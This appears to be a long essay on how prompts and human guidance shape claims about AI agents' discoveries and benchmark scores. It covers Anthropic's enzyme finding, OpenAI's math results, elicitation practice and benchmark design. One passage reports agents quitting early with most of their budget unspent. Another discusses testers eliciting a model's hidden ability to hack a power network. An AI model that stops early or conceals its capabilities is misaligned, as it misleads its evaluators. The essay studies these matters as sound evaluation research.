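| Directing the later analysis | People |
| Writing and running the code for that analysis | Claude |
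| Laboratory experiments | People |

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026) points out that Anthropic's descriptions of the scientists' role differ. The post limits their involvement to "the initial prompt and the lab work", but the scientists write in the technical report that they directed the later analysis. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the system was found "mostly, though not entirely, by Claude". His description fits the table better than the post's does.

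In the technical report *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues rely on transcripts in which an agent reads the raw DNA and recognises the repeats as unusual. They also found signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA. This is good evidence that the agent spotted the repeats itself, but not that it decided to look there without being prompted.

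Choosing reverse transcriptases was a useful decision. Yoon and colleagues note that bacteria and similar organisms often produce a reverse transcriptase together with a partner protein and some RNA encoded beside it. The new system has much the same layout. A biologist who knows this pattern has good reason to check the DNA near reverse transcriptases. The scientists supplied an important part of the method if their prompt told the agents to check that DNA, but the agents worked that part out themselves if the prompt only asked for interesting enzymes.

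Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, disputed the announcement. According to Bot Mutiny, he told The New York Times that his team had studied the same enzymes for four years and had known about the repeats for more than a year. The team had not published this, but it had shared unpublished work with Claude while using it to write code and draft manuscripts. "It is essentially the same finding," Mestre told CNN, according to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026).

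Even if the Copenhagen team saw the repeats first, Anthropic's agents may have found them independently. The team's knowledge would count as guidance only if it had reached the agents. Mestre worried that Anthropic might have trained its models on his conversations. That would work like an answer leak, but through training rather than the prompt or files. Anthropic replied that it does not train Claude on user transcripts and that its molecular biology team cannot access them. It also said it knew of no previously published work describing the system, which is compatible with Mestre's account of unpublished work.

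Mestre does not allege deliberate copying and says he cannot demonstrate it. He told CNN he finds it more plausible that the search involved more prior knowledge and human direction than "autonomous discovery" implies. Ilya Finkelstein, a biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, noted that four of the technical report's six authors are senior molecular biologists. They could have written expert guidance, but this doesn't show that they did. Anthropic says the search ran "without human intervention", but that could be true even if a person put a detailed plan in the prompt before the search started.

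Some biologists doubt that noticing the repeats was the hard part. *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026) relays a widely shared post arguing that odd clusters of genes and repeats are often easy to find, and that the real discovery is working out what they do. By that standard, the agents did the easier part alone, and people are directing the harder part, which is unfinished. Yoon and colleagues would answer that experts cannot keep up with inspecting databases this large, so noticing an anomaly is valuable even if an expert would easily recognise it.

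Different records would settle the different disputes:

- The full prompt, with any standing instructions and files the agents received, would show whether people told them where to look.
- Logs of earlier searches would show whether the team kept rewriting the prompt until something interesting turned up.
- Dated drafts from Copenhagen could establish what Mestre's team knew and when.
- An outside auditor with access to Claude's training data could look for the team's unpublished text. Mestre's team called the enzymes "jumbotrons", so that word close to "reverse transcriptase" would be a good thing to search for.

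Anthropic could also measure the effect of the guidance directly by repeating the 21-hour search several times with each version of the prompt, using a model trained before the announcement. If agents with the shorter prompt still reported the repeats about as often, the deleted guidance could not explain the discovery.

### Thousands of mathematics problems

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to, or progress on, 372 mathematics problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (October 2026). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026) that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt.

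OpenAI gave readers less information about its earlier results. In February 2026, the company attempted First Proof, a set of ten research problems whose solutions mathematicians had kept unpublished. OpenAI believed that at least five of its proofs were probably correct, but its staff had exchanged messages with the models during the attempt. It later added an appendix of prompts meant to "simulate our manual interactions". These prompts are less informative than the actual messages would have been. In August, OpenAI announced solutions to ten problems on which no one had made progress for at least a decade, for under $2,000 each. Willison (2026) observed that the company did not say how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success.

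The October figures supply that missing number. They are also strong evidence that people did not supply the ideas, if only the problem statement changed from one prompt to the next. If the shared text were 1,000 words long, for example, it would contain one word for every four of the 4,000 problems, far too little to hint at how to solve each one. The problems were also open, so whoever wrote the prompt could not have known the answers, which is the condition under which Clever Hans failed.

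A shared prompt can still contain general advice, such as trying small cases first, looking for a counterexample, or continuing after a failed attempt. When Anthropic used Claude to look for weaknesses in cryptography, one prompt included "again we are not looking for low hanging fruit". This contains no information about cryptography, but it might stop the model from settling for an easy result. Such advice may raise the score a lot, but any user could have it too, as with the tips in Deep Research Bench.

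The word "mostly" leaves room for many exceptions. If 90 percent of the problems got a single prompt, about 400 got something else, which is more than the 372 with solutions or progress. Every success could have come from the exceptions. That is very unlikely, but a reader can't rule it out from these totals. Reporting how many of the 372 came from a single prompt would show whether it happened.

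People can also help in ways that leave no trace in the prompt:

- **Choosing the problems.** Somebody decided which 4,000 problems to pose. If they favoured problems that seemed suited to the model, its success rate on other problems could be much lower.
- **Stating them.** Turning a vague question into a precise conjecture can take mathematicians years. A model that proves the conjecture has solved the problem, but has not shown that it could have thought of a question worth asking.
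- **Selecting the results.** A single prompt is not necessarily a single attempt. As in chat, extra tries raise the success rate if someone can pick out the correct answer.

Selection is less of a worry in mathematics than elsewhere, because a program can often do the selecting. The Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026) reports that about 45 percent of the 722 manuscripts came with code that a computer can check. The rest depended on other kinds of checking, and OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 within a day because of a sign error.

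For someone with an open problem of their own, the success rate is more useful than the number of solved problems. The model solved or made progress on about 9 percent of the problems it was given. That is a remarkable rate for open problems, but the user should still expect most attempts to fail.

A result can also seem to have taken a single prompt when the earlier conversation is left out. OpenAI describes how the mathematician Ernest Ryu used ChatGPT over three nights to find a proof about an optimisation method. Ryu kept track of which approaches had failed and which looked promising, and on the third night he recognised that one of the model's steps was different enough to be useful. The result concerned continuous time, and a single prompt then turned it into the corresponding statement about the algorithm's separate steps. Anyone who saw only that last exchange would think the model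 had worked far more independently than it did, since OpenAI's account makes clear that Ryu directed much of the search.

### Who led the work inside the laboratories

AI companies also estimate how much of their own research their models direct. In a post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic (September 2026) estimated that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 percent in February. Google DeepMind reported in October that about 88 percent of its code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (Decrypt, October 2026).

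Google DeepMind's 88 percent and Anthropic's 26 percent measure different things, so the remaining 12 percent of Google DeepMind's code can't be compared with Anthropic's figure. Google DeepMind's 88 percent covers every change in which a person steered or contributed, including changes where the AI may have done most of the thinking. Anthropic's 26 percent is the share of work that Claude led, according to ratings from Anthropic's own models, and people still supervised that work.

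Both figures could even describe the same workplace. Suppose a team makes 100 code changes of equal size:

| What happened | Changes | AI led? | Human steered or contributed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent planned and finished the change alone | 12 | Yes | No |
| The agent planned the change and an engineer corrected a detail | 14 | Yes | Yes |
| An engineer planned the change and the agent wrote most of it | 74 | No | Yes |

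AI led 26 percent of these changes, and a human steered or contributed to 88 percent. Real changes would also differ in size and importance, and research includes work that never becomes a code change, such as deciding which experiment to run.

Deciding who led a project is hard even with a full log. An engineer who writes "use the other dataset" may have made the decision the whole project depends on, while the agent wrote thousands of lines of code. A rater who judges by the amount of text would credit the agent. Since Anthropic's raters are its own models, it would help if people who know the projects independently rated a sample of the same work.

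Another Anthropic experiment comes closer to testing the third premise, that an agent left to itself would get some decisions wrong. It compared the next step Claude proposed at difficult points in real research sessions with the step a researcher chose. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude matched the human's judgement 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026. A mismatch is not always a mistake, because Claude's step may have been just as good or better. Still, unlike the two company-wide percentages, this comparison covers individual decisions that a person would otherwise make.

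### What a discovery report should disclose

First Proof offers a precedent. According to aichats, in *DeepMind and OpenAI autonomously tackle First Proof*, anyone who submits an AI-assisted proof to its public track must include the complete conversation and a record of the cost or the number of tokens. A similar rule would suit other fields, with some additions:

- **The full prompts.** These include standing instructions, files and any advice built into the program that runs the agent. A description of their length is not enough. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* mentions a chemical analysis that Claude completed from raw files and "a two-sentence prompt", but two sentences are plenty to name a method.
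- **The number of attempts.** Readers need to know how many problems the laboratory tried, how many times it tried each one, which earlier prompts it abandoned, and who or what selected the results.
- **Every human intervention.** The log should cover corrections, decisions to continue or stop, and any point at which a person chose what to pursue next.
- **What the people already knew.** This means relevant unpublished results as well as expertise that shaped the instructions. In an account of rare-disease diagnosis, Anthropic states openly that a team interviewed an expert, wrote down the diagnostic steps and taught them to Claude, which then performed well. A reader of that account can tell where the method came from.

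## Whether an agent should be tested with help

Even full disclosure of the prompts tells readers only what help an agent had, not whether it should have had it. That depends on what they want to learn from the score. According to the first premise, people read a score as the agent's ability at the whole task, but a test can answer at least three different questions:

- What can the agent do with the best prompt anyone can write for it?
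- What does it do for a typical user, who may leave out requirements or give bad advice?
- What does it do from a bare goal, meaning a complete specification with no method guidance?

*Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI abilities, says that a claim about what a model can do is "really just a claim about a testing configuration" if it leaves out how testers prompted and equipped the model.

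### Three agents, three rankings

Suppose the rail company tries three invented agents on many questions like the one about the timetable. The agents differ in how often they choose a sound method unaided, and in how often they carry out a sound method without a mistake:

| Agent | Chooses a sound method | Carries it out correctly | Score with the best prompt | Score with typical users | Score from a bare goal |
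|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 96% | 96 | 48 | 38 |
| B | 90% | 84% | 84 | 42 | 76 |
| C | 75% | 80% | 80 | 70 | 60 |

The best prompt names a sound method, so the score depends only on how well the agent executes it. Given only a goal, the agent must also choose the method, and its score is the product of its skill at choosing and its skill at executing. Half of typical users recommend a sound method and half recommend an unsound one. Agents A and B follow either recommendation, while Agent C ignores bad advice and chooses its own method. Agent A therefore ranks first with the best prompt, second with typical users and last when given only a goal.

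Rankings also change in real tests. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 87 tasks with and without "Skills", which are folders of expert instructions that an agent can open when it needs them. Gemini 3.5 Flash and GLM 5.1 ran in the same agent program. Without Skills, Gemini passed 41 percent of its runs and GLM passed 33 percent. With Skills, Gemini passed 48 percent and GLM passed 58 percent.

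Finding the best prompt takes a separate search for each model. In *Optimization before Evaluation*, Sadjoli, Siefken and colleagues (2026) used a program to improve the instructions for each of five chat models from 2024. They compared the models' rankings before and after with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. Tau averaged 0.23 over eight datasets. On school arithmetic, a small model with 8 billion parameters moved to the top. The researchers ran each search only once, so luck may explain some of the changes.

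The fourth premise lacked a count of what typical users type, which *RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon and colleagues, 2026) provides for programming. Of 718 opening requests to coding agents, 88 percent only stated the problem, at most with minor details such as a link. Only 7 percent of the tasks in two standard benchmarks were that sparse. Users may add more detail later in the conversation.

When Kim and colleagues rewrote 381 benchmark tasks to match real requests, the success rates of seven models fell by 6.4 points on average. Much of the drop probably occurred because the rewritten tasks specified less of what was wanted. In a separate test on bug reports, deleting the description of what the program should do lowered scores by 8 points, while deleting the steps to reproduce the bug made no measurable difference. On the rewritten tasks, MiMo V2.5 Pro rose from fourth place to second, but it passed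 Qwen3.7 Plus by only half a point.

*PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao et al., 2026) found larger changes on 74 web tasks. A language model played different kinds of user, rewrote each request in that user's words and answered the agent's questions. Average task completion across nine agents fell from 69 to 44 percent. When the simulated users were older adults, Gemini 3.8 Flash dropped from second place to seventh and Grok 4.6 rose from sixth to first. This is evidence that rankings depend on the request, but weaker evidence that Grok would serve older adults best, because real older adults may write quite differently.

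### Why safety evaluators look for the best prompt

A serious objection to testing an agent without help is that failing under a poor prompt does not show that the agent lacks the ability. Suppose a laboratory wants to know whether its model could break into a power company's network. The testers write a vague prompt, the model fails, and the laboratory concludes that it can't break in and releases it. A user who writes a better prompt may then discover that it can.

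The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, therefore tries to measure the upper limit of the models' abilities. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* recommends trying different prompts, giving the model suitable tools and fixing obvious failures. It cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. People who could never have written a good prompt can also use one once a skilled person has published it, so the fourth premise no longer holds for them.

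Testing a model with a specialist's prompt shows what it could do for another specialist. To find out what it could do for a novice without access to such a prompt, the tester has to withhold the specialist's knowledge. AISI says that malicious users differ in their skill at elicitation, knowledge of the subject and computing resources, and that elicitation experiments can help model those differences.

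The program that runs the model, often called a scaffold, can matter as much as the prompt. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, compared three scaffolds on a benchmark of general assistant tasks. One let the model alternate between planning and acting, one made it write a plan first, and one divided the work between a planner, an actor and a reviewer. On the harder tasks, the choice of scaffold changed Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy by 28 points. That figure excludes runs affected by a software fault, and counting them as failures reduces the gap to 14 points. The simplest scaffold also had different tools, which may explain part of the gap. GPT-5.5's accuracy varied by only 6 points, so testing models with the same scaffold can put some at a much greater disadvantage than others.

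A tight limit on tokens can also hide ability. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) compare testing under such a limit to testing a human expert under severe time pressure. Raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens increased scores on FrontierMath, a benchmark of difficult mathematics, by about 12 points, although they used only 12 of its problems. On medical questions, a much larger increase in the limit barely improved scores.

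### Agents that stop too early

Experiments published in June 2026 tested how much an agent improves when it gets general encouragement and a better scaffold. Claude Opus 4.6 had to write instructions that would make another model produce poems a hidden judge liked. It could spend a limited budget on having sample poems scored. The experimenters tried several changes:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
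| Telling the agent that near-perfect scores were possible | Much better results without buying more scores |
| Telling it to work harder after every submission | In 13 of 15 runs, the agent claimed to have run out of useful ideas, on average with over half the budget left |
| Withholding the final evaluation until it had spent 95 percent of the budget | The agent wasted scores on large batches of poems from instructions it had already tested |
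| Replacing it after each submission with a fresh agent that got its notes and files | Among the best results |
| Summarising its history more often, to keep its working text short | Among the best results |

Combining general advice with the fresh agents roughly doubled the final score at every budget. The advice was that the task could be learned and that it would help to test varied ideas and compare good and bad examples, with nothing about what the judge liked. With GPT-5.5 in place of Claude, one message about what was achievable raised the score from 0.13 to 0.41.

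The agents had evidently been capable of much better work than they did by default. But besides encouraging them, the message told them that a score of about 9 was achievable and that 4 was far from the best. Someone with a new optimisation problem rarely knows what score is possible. Knowing that a good solution exists can be very valuable in research, because it gives people a reason not to give up or settle for a small improvement. The experimenters could have sent the same message for tasks where it was false, to see how much effort the agents wasted.

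### Raising effort or supplying knowledge

Elicitation can therefore include help that a bare-goal test is meant to exclude. A sentence in the prompt supplies no knowledge of the problem if it would be equally true and useful on any task, and if someone who understood the test equipment but knew nothing about the problem could have written it. Such a sentence can still raise effort or correct a false belief about the test. "You have two hours and may run code" meets both conditions, but "Check the lines that kept the old timetable" doesn't. The message about near-perfect scores also fails, because its author had to know what was achievable.

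METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, publishes guidance on accounting for abilities that a test has not elicited. It distinguishes real limitations from "spurious" failures, such as an agent refusing to start because it wrongly believes it has no internet access. The tester either corrects a spurious failure and reruns the task, or counts the task as a success. METR warns that this can overestimate a model's abilities if testers treat real failures as spurious. A tester who knows the answer can easily make this mistake, because the missing step looks obvious to them.

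As in chat, "keep trying" is neutral only if the agent receives it after both right and wrong answers. McFadyen and colleagues measured this effect on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of hard questions from many academic fields. In one condition, the model received only a message that its answer had been saved and that it could refine the answer or try another approach. In the other, the message also included whether the answer was right. Further submissions added 9 points in the first condition and 25 in the second. Even the 9 points overstate the improvement, because a run counted as a success if any of its answers was correct.

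A list of tools is fair if it describes everything the agent can use. Without such a list, the agent may fail only because it doesn't know it can run code. But a list chosen for one problem can reveal the method. If the rail company's agent has 200 statistical functions and the prompt mentions only the one for difference in differences, the tester has made the main decision, which is what method to use. Listing all 200 would leave that to the agent.

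A reusable file of expert instructions can supply knowledge without giving the solution to a particular problem. SkillsBench requires each file to cover a class of problems and rejects any that contain expected outputs, exact solution commands or task-specific numbers. Its prompts never say which file to use. Even with these restrictions, the files raised the average pass rate from 34 to 51 percent.

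That gain probably overstates the benefit on ordinary tasks, because the benchmark excluded tasks on which the files made no measurable difference. When three of the agents wrote their own files first, they scored 8 to 12 points lower than with no files. This suggests that the gain came from the experts' knowledge, although writing the files also took effort away from the task, and agents sometimes failed to find what they had written.

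Whether a test should include such a file depends on whether users will have it. If a company installs the file for every employee, a test meant to represent typical users should include it, along with the other files the company installs. *SkillBuffBench* (2026) points out that agents in actual use commonly have a library of these files, most of them irrelevant to the task at hand. If a test supplies only the relevant file, the agent doesn't have to choose which one to use, as it would at work.

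Naming a method in the prompt is the clearest case of supplying knowledge, unless the method is part of the specification. A regulator might require the rail company to use difference in differences so that its figures are comparable with those of other companies. The prompt then has to name the method, because an answer obtained in another way would be wrong for this purpose. The test no longer shows whether the agent would have thought of the method, but the job doesn't require the agent to do so.

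### Giving people the same instructions

New employees get instructions too, in the form of manuals, examples and advice from colleagues, and nobody concludes from this that they can't do the job. It would be unfair to compare an agent that has only a goal with a professional who has had a full briefing. The obvious remedy is to give both the same prompt.

However, the same prompt may not help a person and an agent equally. Suppose a statistician answers 90 percent of the rail company's questions correctly when given only the goal, and 92 percent when the prompt also names the method. An agent scores 40 percent with only the goal and 90 percent with the method. They look almost equal if both get the method. But the prompt gave the agent knowledge the statistician already had, and the company would need a statistician to write the prompt. SkillsBench similarly describes its files as knowledge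 that a specialist has from the first day on the job.

A short request can also favour the person over the agent, because it may contain abbreviations that everyone in the office understands or depend on a conversation from the previous week. A colleague who knows this background can choose a sensible method, while the agent has to guess. Adding the background to the prompt would make the comparison fairer without giving the agent a better method than the person has.

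The same text does not help all agents equally. Cheng and Xing (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility*, gave the same files to nine combinations of model and agent program. On about 37 percent of 87 tasks, the files helped some combinations and hurt others. Some of these reversals may be due to chance, but agents also struggled to carry out the recommended procedures in the run records. A prompt that testers have revised many times for one agent is likely to favour that agent over other agents and over people reading the prompt for the first time.

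A better comparison tests both people and agents with the bare-goal prompt and the guided prompt, to show how much the prompt writer's knowledge helps each. The two prompts need separate groups of people, because someone who has read the method cannot forget it, whereas a tester can restart an agent with no memory of the earlier run. The participants should also resemble the people who would otherwise do the work. Guidance that adds little for a specialist might double a beginner's score, so the meaning of "human level" would depend on which of them was tested.

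### What a success or failure supports

If an agent succeeds with heavy guidance, the tester can claim that it can carry out that kind of plan. That may be enough for a buyer whose staff can write such plans. If the agent succeeds when given only a goal, the tester can claim that it can do the whole task, including choosing a method. But this doesn't show that the agent would have thought of the goal itself or noticed that a different question was more important.

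A failure is not evidence against either claim until someone has checked the test. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) found that 4.7 percent of the failures it examined came from broken tasks, including some where the agent ran into defunct search engines or tests meant to keep out bots. It is harder to check whether a task's wording caused a failure. *DSABench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents work across several databases, reports that unclear tasks may account for some of its low scores, but it could not determine how much.

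Sometimes an agent is marked as failing because it did what the user asked. In one PersonaCUABench task, a simulated older user wanted to confirm a fixed price before the agent sent a job offer. The agent stopped before sending it, and the user gave it the top satisfaction rating. The grader recorded a failure because the original task required a sent offer. Stops that users had asked for made up 11 percent of the cases in which a rewritten request scored lower than the original.

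When an agent fails with a detailed prompt, the tester should also try a shorter one, because the guidance may have caused the failure. When it fails with only a goal, the next run should add a larger budget, general encouragement and a complete list of tools, but still no method. If the agent then succeeds, it was capable of the whole task and the first test did not show it. If it succeeds only after the prompt names the method, it probably does not reliably choose that method on its own.

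## Writing questions that are clear without giving away the method

An agent should be able to solve a test task if, and only if, it has the ability under test, a condition that *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) calls task validity. A prompt that doesn't make the goal clear breaks this condition, because an expert who reads it in another reasonable way fails despite having the ability. Explaining the method in the prompt also breaks it, because an agent that couldn't have planned the work itself can pass by following the instructions.

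It is tempting to conclude that authors must settle for something between a vague prompt and a helpful one. But specification fixes the target, while method guidance describes the route to it. An author can usually change one and leave the other alone, as four versions of the timetable request illustrate:

| | Target left open | Target fixed |
|---|---|---|
| **No route given** | "Did the new timetable cut delays?" | The same question with the lines, months, unit and definition of delay |
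| **Route given** | "Did the new timetable cut delays? Compare with the lines that kept the old one." | The full specification plus the instruction to subtract the change on the other lines |

The prompt at the bottom left gives away the hard step but is still vague, so an agent that reports the share of trains more than five minutes late would fail. Authors can easily write a prompt like this if they respond to complaints about a vague question by adding advice. A test of the whole task needs the prompt at the top right.

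### The Terminal-Bench rules

Bercovich (2026), in *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task*, argues that many benchmark questions are bad because people habitually write them like prompts for daily work. Repetition, examples and warnings make sense in those prompts because the aim is for the agent to succeed, but a benchmark is meant to test whether it can. Bercovich, who reviews tasks for Terminal-Bench, compares a good task to an interview question for a principal engineer, who has to reach the answer without hints.

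The main rule is to describe the end state and leave out the steps. In one of Bercovich's own tasks, the agent must install Windows XP in a virtual machine, give the administrator account a certain name, make the screen viewable over the web, and leave the machine running at the login screen. The instructions are short and do not explain how to do this. The agent has to work out that it must rebuild the installation disc with a file containing the answer to every setup question, because otherwise the installer will stop and wait for mouse clicks. The installation takes 30 to 60 minutes, and any answer missing from that file can ruin the attempt.

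If the instructions don't specify a method, the grader has to accept any method that works. Terminal-Bench therefore grades outcomes, and a task may not require a particular text editor when another would produce the same file. Bercovich describes a file-permissions task with two sets of tests. One set checked that the right people could perform the right operations. The other inspected the permission settings directly, so it might have rejected a different arrangement with the same effect. The Windows task's grader has a similar weakness. It confirms the administrator account by looking for a picture file that, according to Bercovich, exists only if certain setup scripts ran, so an agent that created the account another way might fail.

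Asking whether two experts would write equivalent graders is a stricter test than asking whether they would give the same answer. Two statisticians might both answer "1 minute" to the timetable question but disagree about whether to accept 1.3, which they would have to decide when writing a grader. When an author insists that a missing detail is standard in the field, Terminal-Bench reviewers ask for an authoritative source, much as Wikipedia does.

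Bercovich also wants prompts to be brief, because every extra word might add an ambiguity or a requirement that the grader doesn't check. Long instructions about the output format are a common example. An agent that writes a dollar sign where the grader accepts only a plain number fails on formatting, which the author rarely meant to measure.

### Checking a question before using it

A hard question can produce a low score, but so can an unclear one. In *Good Benchmarks*, Bercovich offers checks that help distinguish the two cases.

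When a reviewer and an author disagree about whether a prompt is missing a fact, the author can add it and run the agents again. If the score barely changes, the omission didn't make the task hard. If the task becomes very easy, Bercovich concludes that the task was weak.

That conclusion is too strong, because the score can jump for two reasons. The agent may have had no way to work out the fact, such as the rail analyst's private decision to ignore Sundays. Or the agent could have found the fact, and finding it was the task. For example, telling the agent that delays also dropped on lines whose timetables hadn't changed would make the timetable question easy, but that information is already in the file. One way to check which reason applies is to ask an expert who doesn't know the fact to find it using only what the agent has.

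In *SWE-sweep*, Lieret, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave agents whole software projects and asked them to find and fix the bugs. On 20 projects, GPT-5.6 Sol fixed 4.8 percent of the bugs when given no information about them and 75.3 percent when the prompt included users' reports of them. By Bercovich's rule, this jump would count against the benchmark, but the agents had mostly missed bugs that they could have found. Lieret and colleagues had kept only bugs that a reader could recognise from the project itself, for example because the code contradicted its documentation. Three language models all had to agree that a bug qualified, which eliminated 40 percent of the candidates. Human reviewers then checked a sample of 50, and for 98 percent of these, three out of four reviewers agreed with the models.

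The question writer can also name the method for a trial run, to check that the grader accepts a well-guided agent's result. If the agent still fails, Bercovich advises examining the grader more closely.

A pass on this check shows only that the grader accepts the method the author had in mind. The author should therefore also ask an expert to solve the task in another way, and run that solution through the grader:

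| Agent told the method | Expert using another sound method | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Passes | Passes | The grader is fair, at least to these two methods |
| Passes | Fails | The grader or prompt depends on the author's method |
| Fails | Passes | The agent cannot carry out the method |
| Fails | Fails | The grader, files or prompt contain a fault |

**Deleting words is a bad way to make a question harder.** Writers who start with a working prompt and cut it until the agent fails often have no evidence that anyone could reconstruct the missing part. It is a warning sign when several agents give the same wrong answer, because they may all have read the question in the same reasonable way, which the grader marks wrong.

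Testers who measure the guidance gap also delete words, as in CompMat-Bench's paired prompts. They decide beforehand which sentences are guidance, delete those, check that the target is still unique, and accept whatever score results. Authors who want a hard question instead keep cutting until the score drops, and the cuts most likely to lower it are the ones that break the question.

### A leaf model without its constants

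In *Hard Benchmarks Should Not Become Coding Tricks*, Koutian Wu describes a dispute over a task about photosynthesis. The agent had to model how a leaf takes in carbon dioxide and how far its pores open under given environmental conditions. A grader compared the results with those of a reference program. Agents were failing, and a reviewer asked whether it was for the right reason.

Wu had a coding agent examine the task. The agent found that the instructions had a clear error, since they gave several cases the same conditions while the data used five different sets. It then considered other choices a plant scientist could defend, such as a different Michaelis constant, the carbon dioxide concentration at which an enzyme works at half its maximum speed. Some of these choices failed the grader badly.

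Wu refused to list every constant and equation in the prompt, because the agent would then only have to write a program, which current agents do very well. But if the prompt had stayed as it was, experts who used a different accepted model would have been marked wrong.

The coding agent first suspected that the reference program was an arbitrary collection of numbers. It then recognised a well-known family of models, which combines the Collatz equations for photosynthesis with the Ball-Berry formula for the leaf's pores. Wu decided to name this family in the prompt, correct the false sentence, and clarify whether the light values could be used in the model directly or had to be adjusted first, since a leaf absorbs only part of the light that reaches it. Wu left out the constants and equations. Wu's rule is to give only enough context to make the target unique.

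The agent still has to find the right papers and constants, and handle night-time and the two main types of photosynthesis. The two parts of the model depend on each other, so the agent must also repeat the calculation until they agree.

Naming the model family would have been method guidance if the task had included measurements from real leaves and asked for the model that explained them best, because choosing the family would then have been the scientific work. An agent that knows the names "Collatz" and "Ball-Berry" can search for them, and Wu lists recovering the right family from sparse context among the abilities worth testing, but this task did not ask the agent to choose a family.

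In the task as Wu describes it, however, the correct answer was the output of one particular model. If several accepted model families could produce an answer from the same inputs, even a skilled agent couldn't tell which one the author had used. The model's name therefore belongs in the specification, even though it also makes the search easier.

Even naming the model might not be enough. If its versions use different constants, two experts could still get different results. The question writer would then need to cite a particular version or have the grader accept a wider range.

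Wu planned to rerun the agents after these small repairs. If they passed easily, Wu would have concluded that the old task had only tested whether agents could cope with an unclear prompt. But an easy pass could also mean that the name gave away the hardest step. One could check by giving the old prompt to several plant scientists. If they chose different families, the prompt was unclear, but if they all chose the same one, they had found something in it that the agents missed. The essay reports no results from a second run, so it isn't known how much the name helped.

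### Problems whose answers are fixed in advance

Scientific benchmarks face this difficulty constantly, because competent analysts often get different results from the same data. Suppose an analysis has six steps, and a competent analyst has an 85 percent chance of making the author's choice at each. If only the author's six choices lead to an accepted answer, the analyst would pass about 38 percent of the time (0.85^6), despite making no mistakes. Such a benchmark would seem very hard even to the best scientists.

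*GeneBench-Pro* (Li and Ho, 2026), a benchmark for OpenAI, has 129 problems, mostly in genomics. Each has what Li and Ho call a minimum viable prompt, which states the scientific question and the quantity to estimate but not the analysis. Each problem has 3 to 13 points where a plausible wrong choice would change the answer, with a median of 6. Li and Ho simulate the data, so they can adjust it until reasonable differences in judgement lead to an accepted answer and plausible mistakes lead to a clearly different one.

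Li and Ho grade against the result that a correct analysis recovers from the files, which is usually not the exact number they put into the simulation. Because of random variation, even a perfect analysis of the files might give 1.1 when the simulated effect was 1.

One problem concerns screening for an inherited condition that a child can have only if both parents carry a faulty gene. The agent gets five tables and must estimate the chance that a person who tested negative is still a carrier, and then the risk that their child with a listed partner would have the condition. The prompt defines all five probabilities the agent must estimate, but it doesn't mention that some apparent deletions in the DNA are false signals, or that the test misses more carriers in one ancestry group than in another.

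The prompt specifies that the partner is a random person from the full list. This helps with the method, because it steers solvers away from using only the partners who have been tested, which is one of the mistakes the problem is designed to catch. But it also makes the target clear, since without it an expert might reasonably have understood "partner" to mean a tested partner.

External experts reviewed 82 of the 129 problems. Some of the resulting repairs show how an author can make a question fairer with or without adding guidance:

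| What the reviewer found | Repair | Effect on the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt did not say that only gene activation caused by a structural change in the DNA counted | Li and Ho added this to the definition | Clearer target |
| The grader rejected a sound method that carried uncertainty about ancestry into the final answer | They made the grader accept it | None |
| The reference solution misapplied a standard method | They corrected the solution | None |
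| Two types of DNA reading gave contradictory evidence | They told agents to use only one type | Clearer target, but the prompt now names part of the method |

As the last repair shows, when the correct answer depends on a particular procedure, an author who defines that answer precisely has to reveal some of the procedure. Bercovich recommends tightening instructions that allow several approaches, because graders are harder to write than instructions, but this risks giving away the method. It is safer to try making the grader accept every sound approach first, then to try changing the data so that sound approaches give the same answer, and to add to the prompt only if neither works.

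A reviewer whom OpenAI quotes in *Introducing GeneBench-Pro* (2026) observes that even small changes of wording can greatly affect which analyses appear permissible. The standard text in the prompts also includes the false claims that the data came from a real experiment and that the quality of agents' reasoning will count towards the grade. The data are simulated, and the grader checks only the answers. These claims presumably discourage shortcuts, but readers need to know about them because they may affect how carefully agents work.

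Simulated data lack some of the irregularities of real studies, as Li and Ho acknowledge. Anthropic's *Evaluating Claude’s bioinformatics research capabilities with BioMysteryBench* (2026) describes 99 questions that use real data instead. The answers come from how the samples were produced or from a separate measurement. For example, a question might ask which gene a laboratory disabled before measuring the activity of other genes. Another asks which virus a patient had, which a separate laboratory test confirmed. The grader looks only at the final answer, so the agent can use any method.

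Anthropic contrasts this with research on metformin, a diabetes drug that works better for some patients than for others. A 2011 study found a genetic variant that predicted who would respond. A trial a year later found no such effect, and an analysis that pooled several groups of patients found a smaller one. If a benchmark had taken its answer from any of these studies, that answer would have depended on the study's choices of method.

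The disadvantage is that authors can ask only about facts that somebody controlled or measured independently, which rules out questions such as why patients respond differently to metformin. Even a known answer may be impossible to find in the data, so Anthropic required each author to submit an analysis showing that the data contained the necessary signal. This is only partly reassuring, because a signal is much easier to find when you know what to look for.

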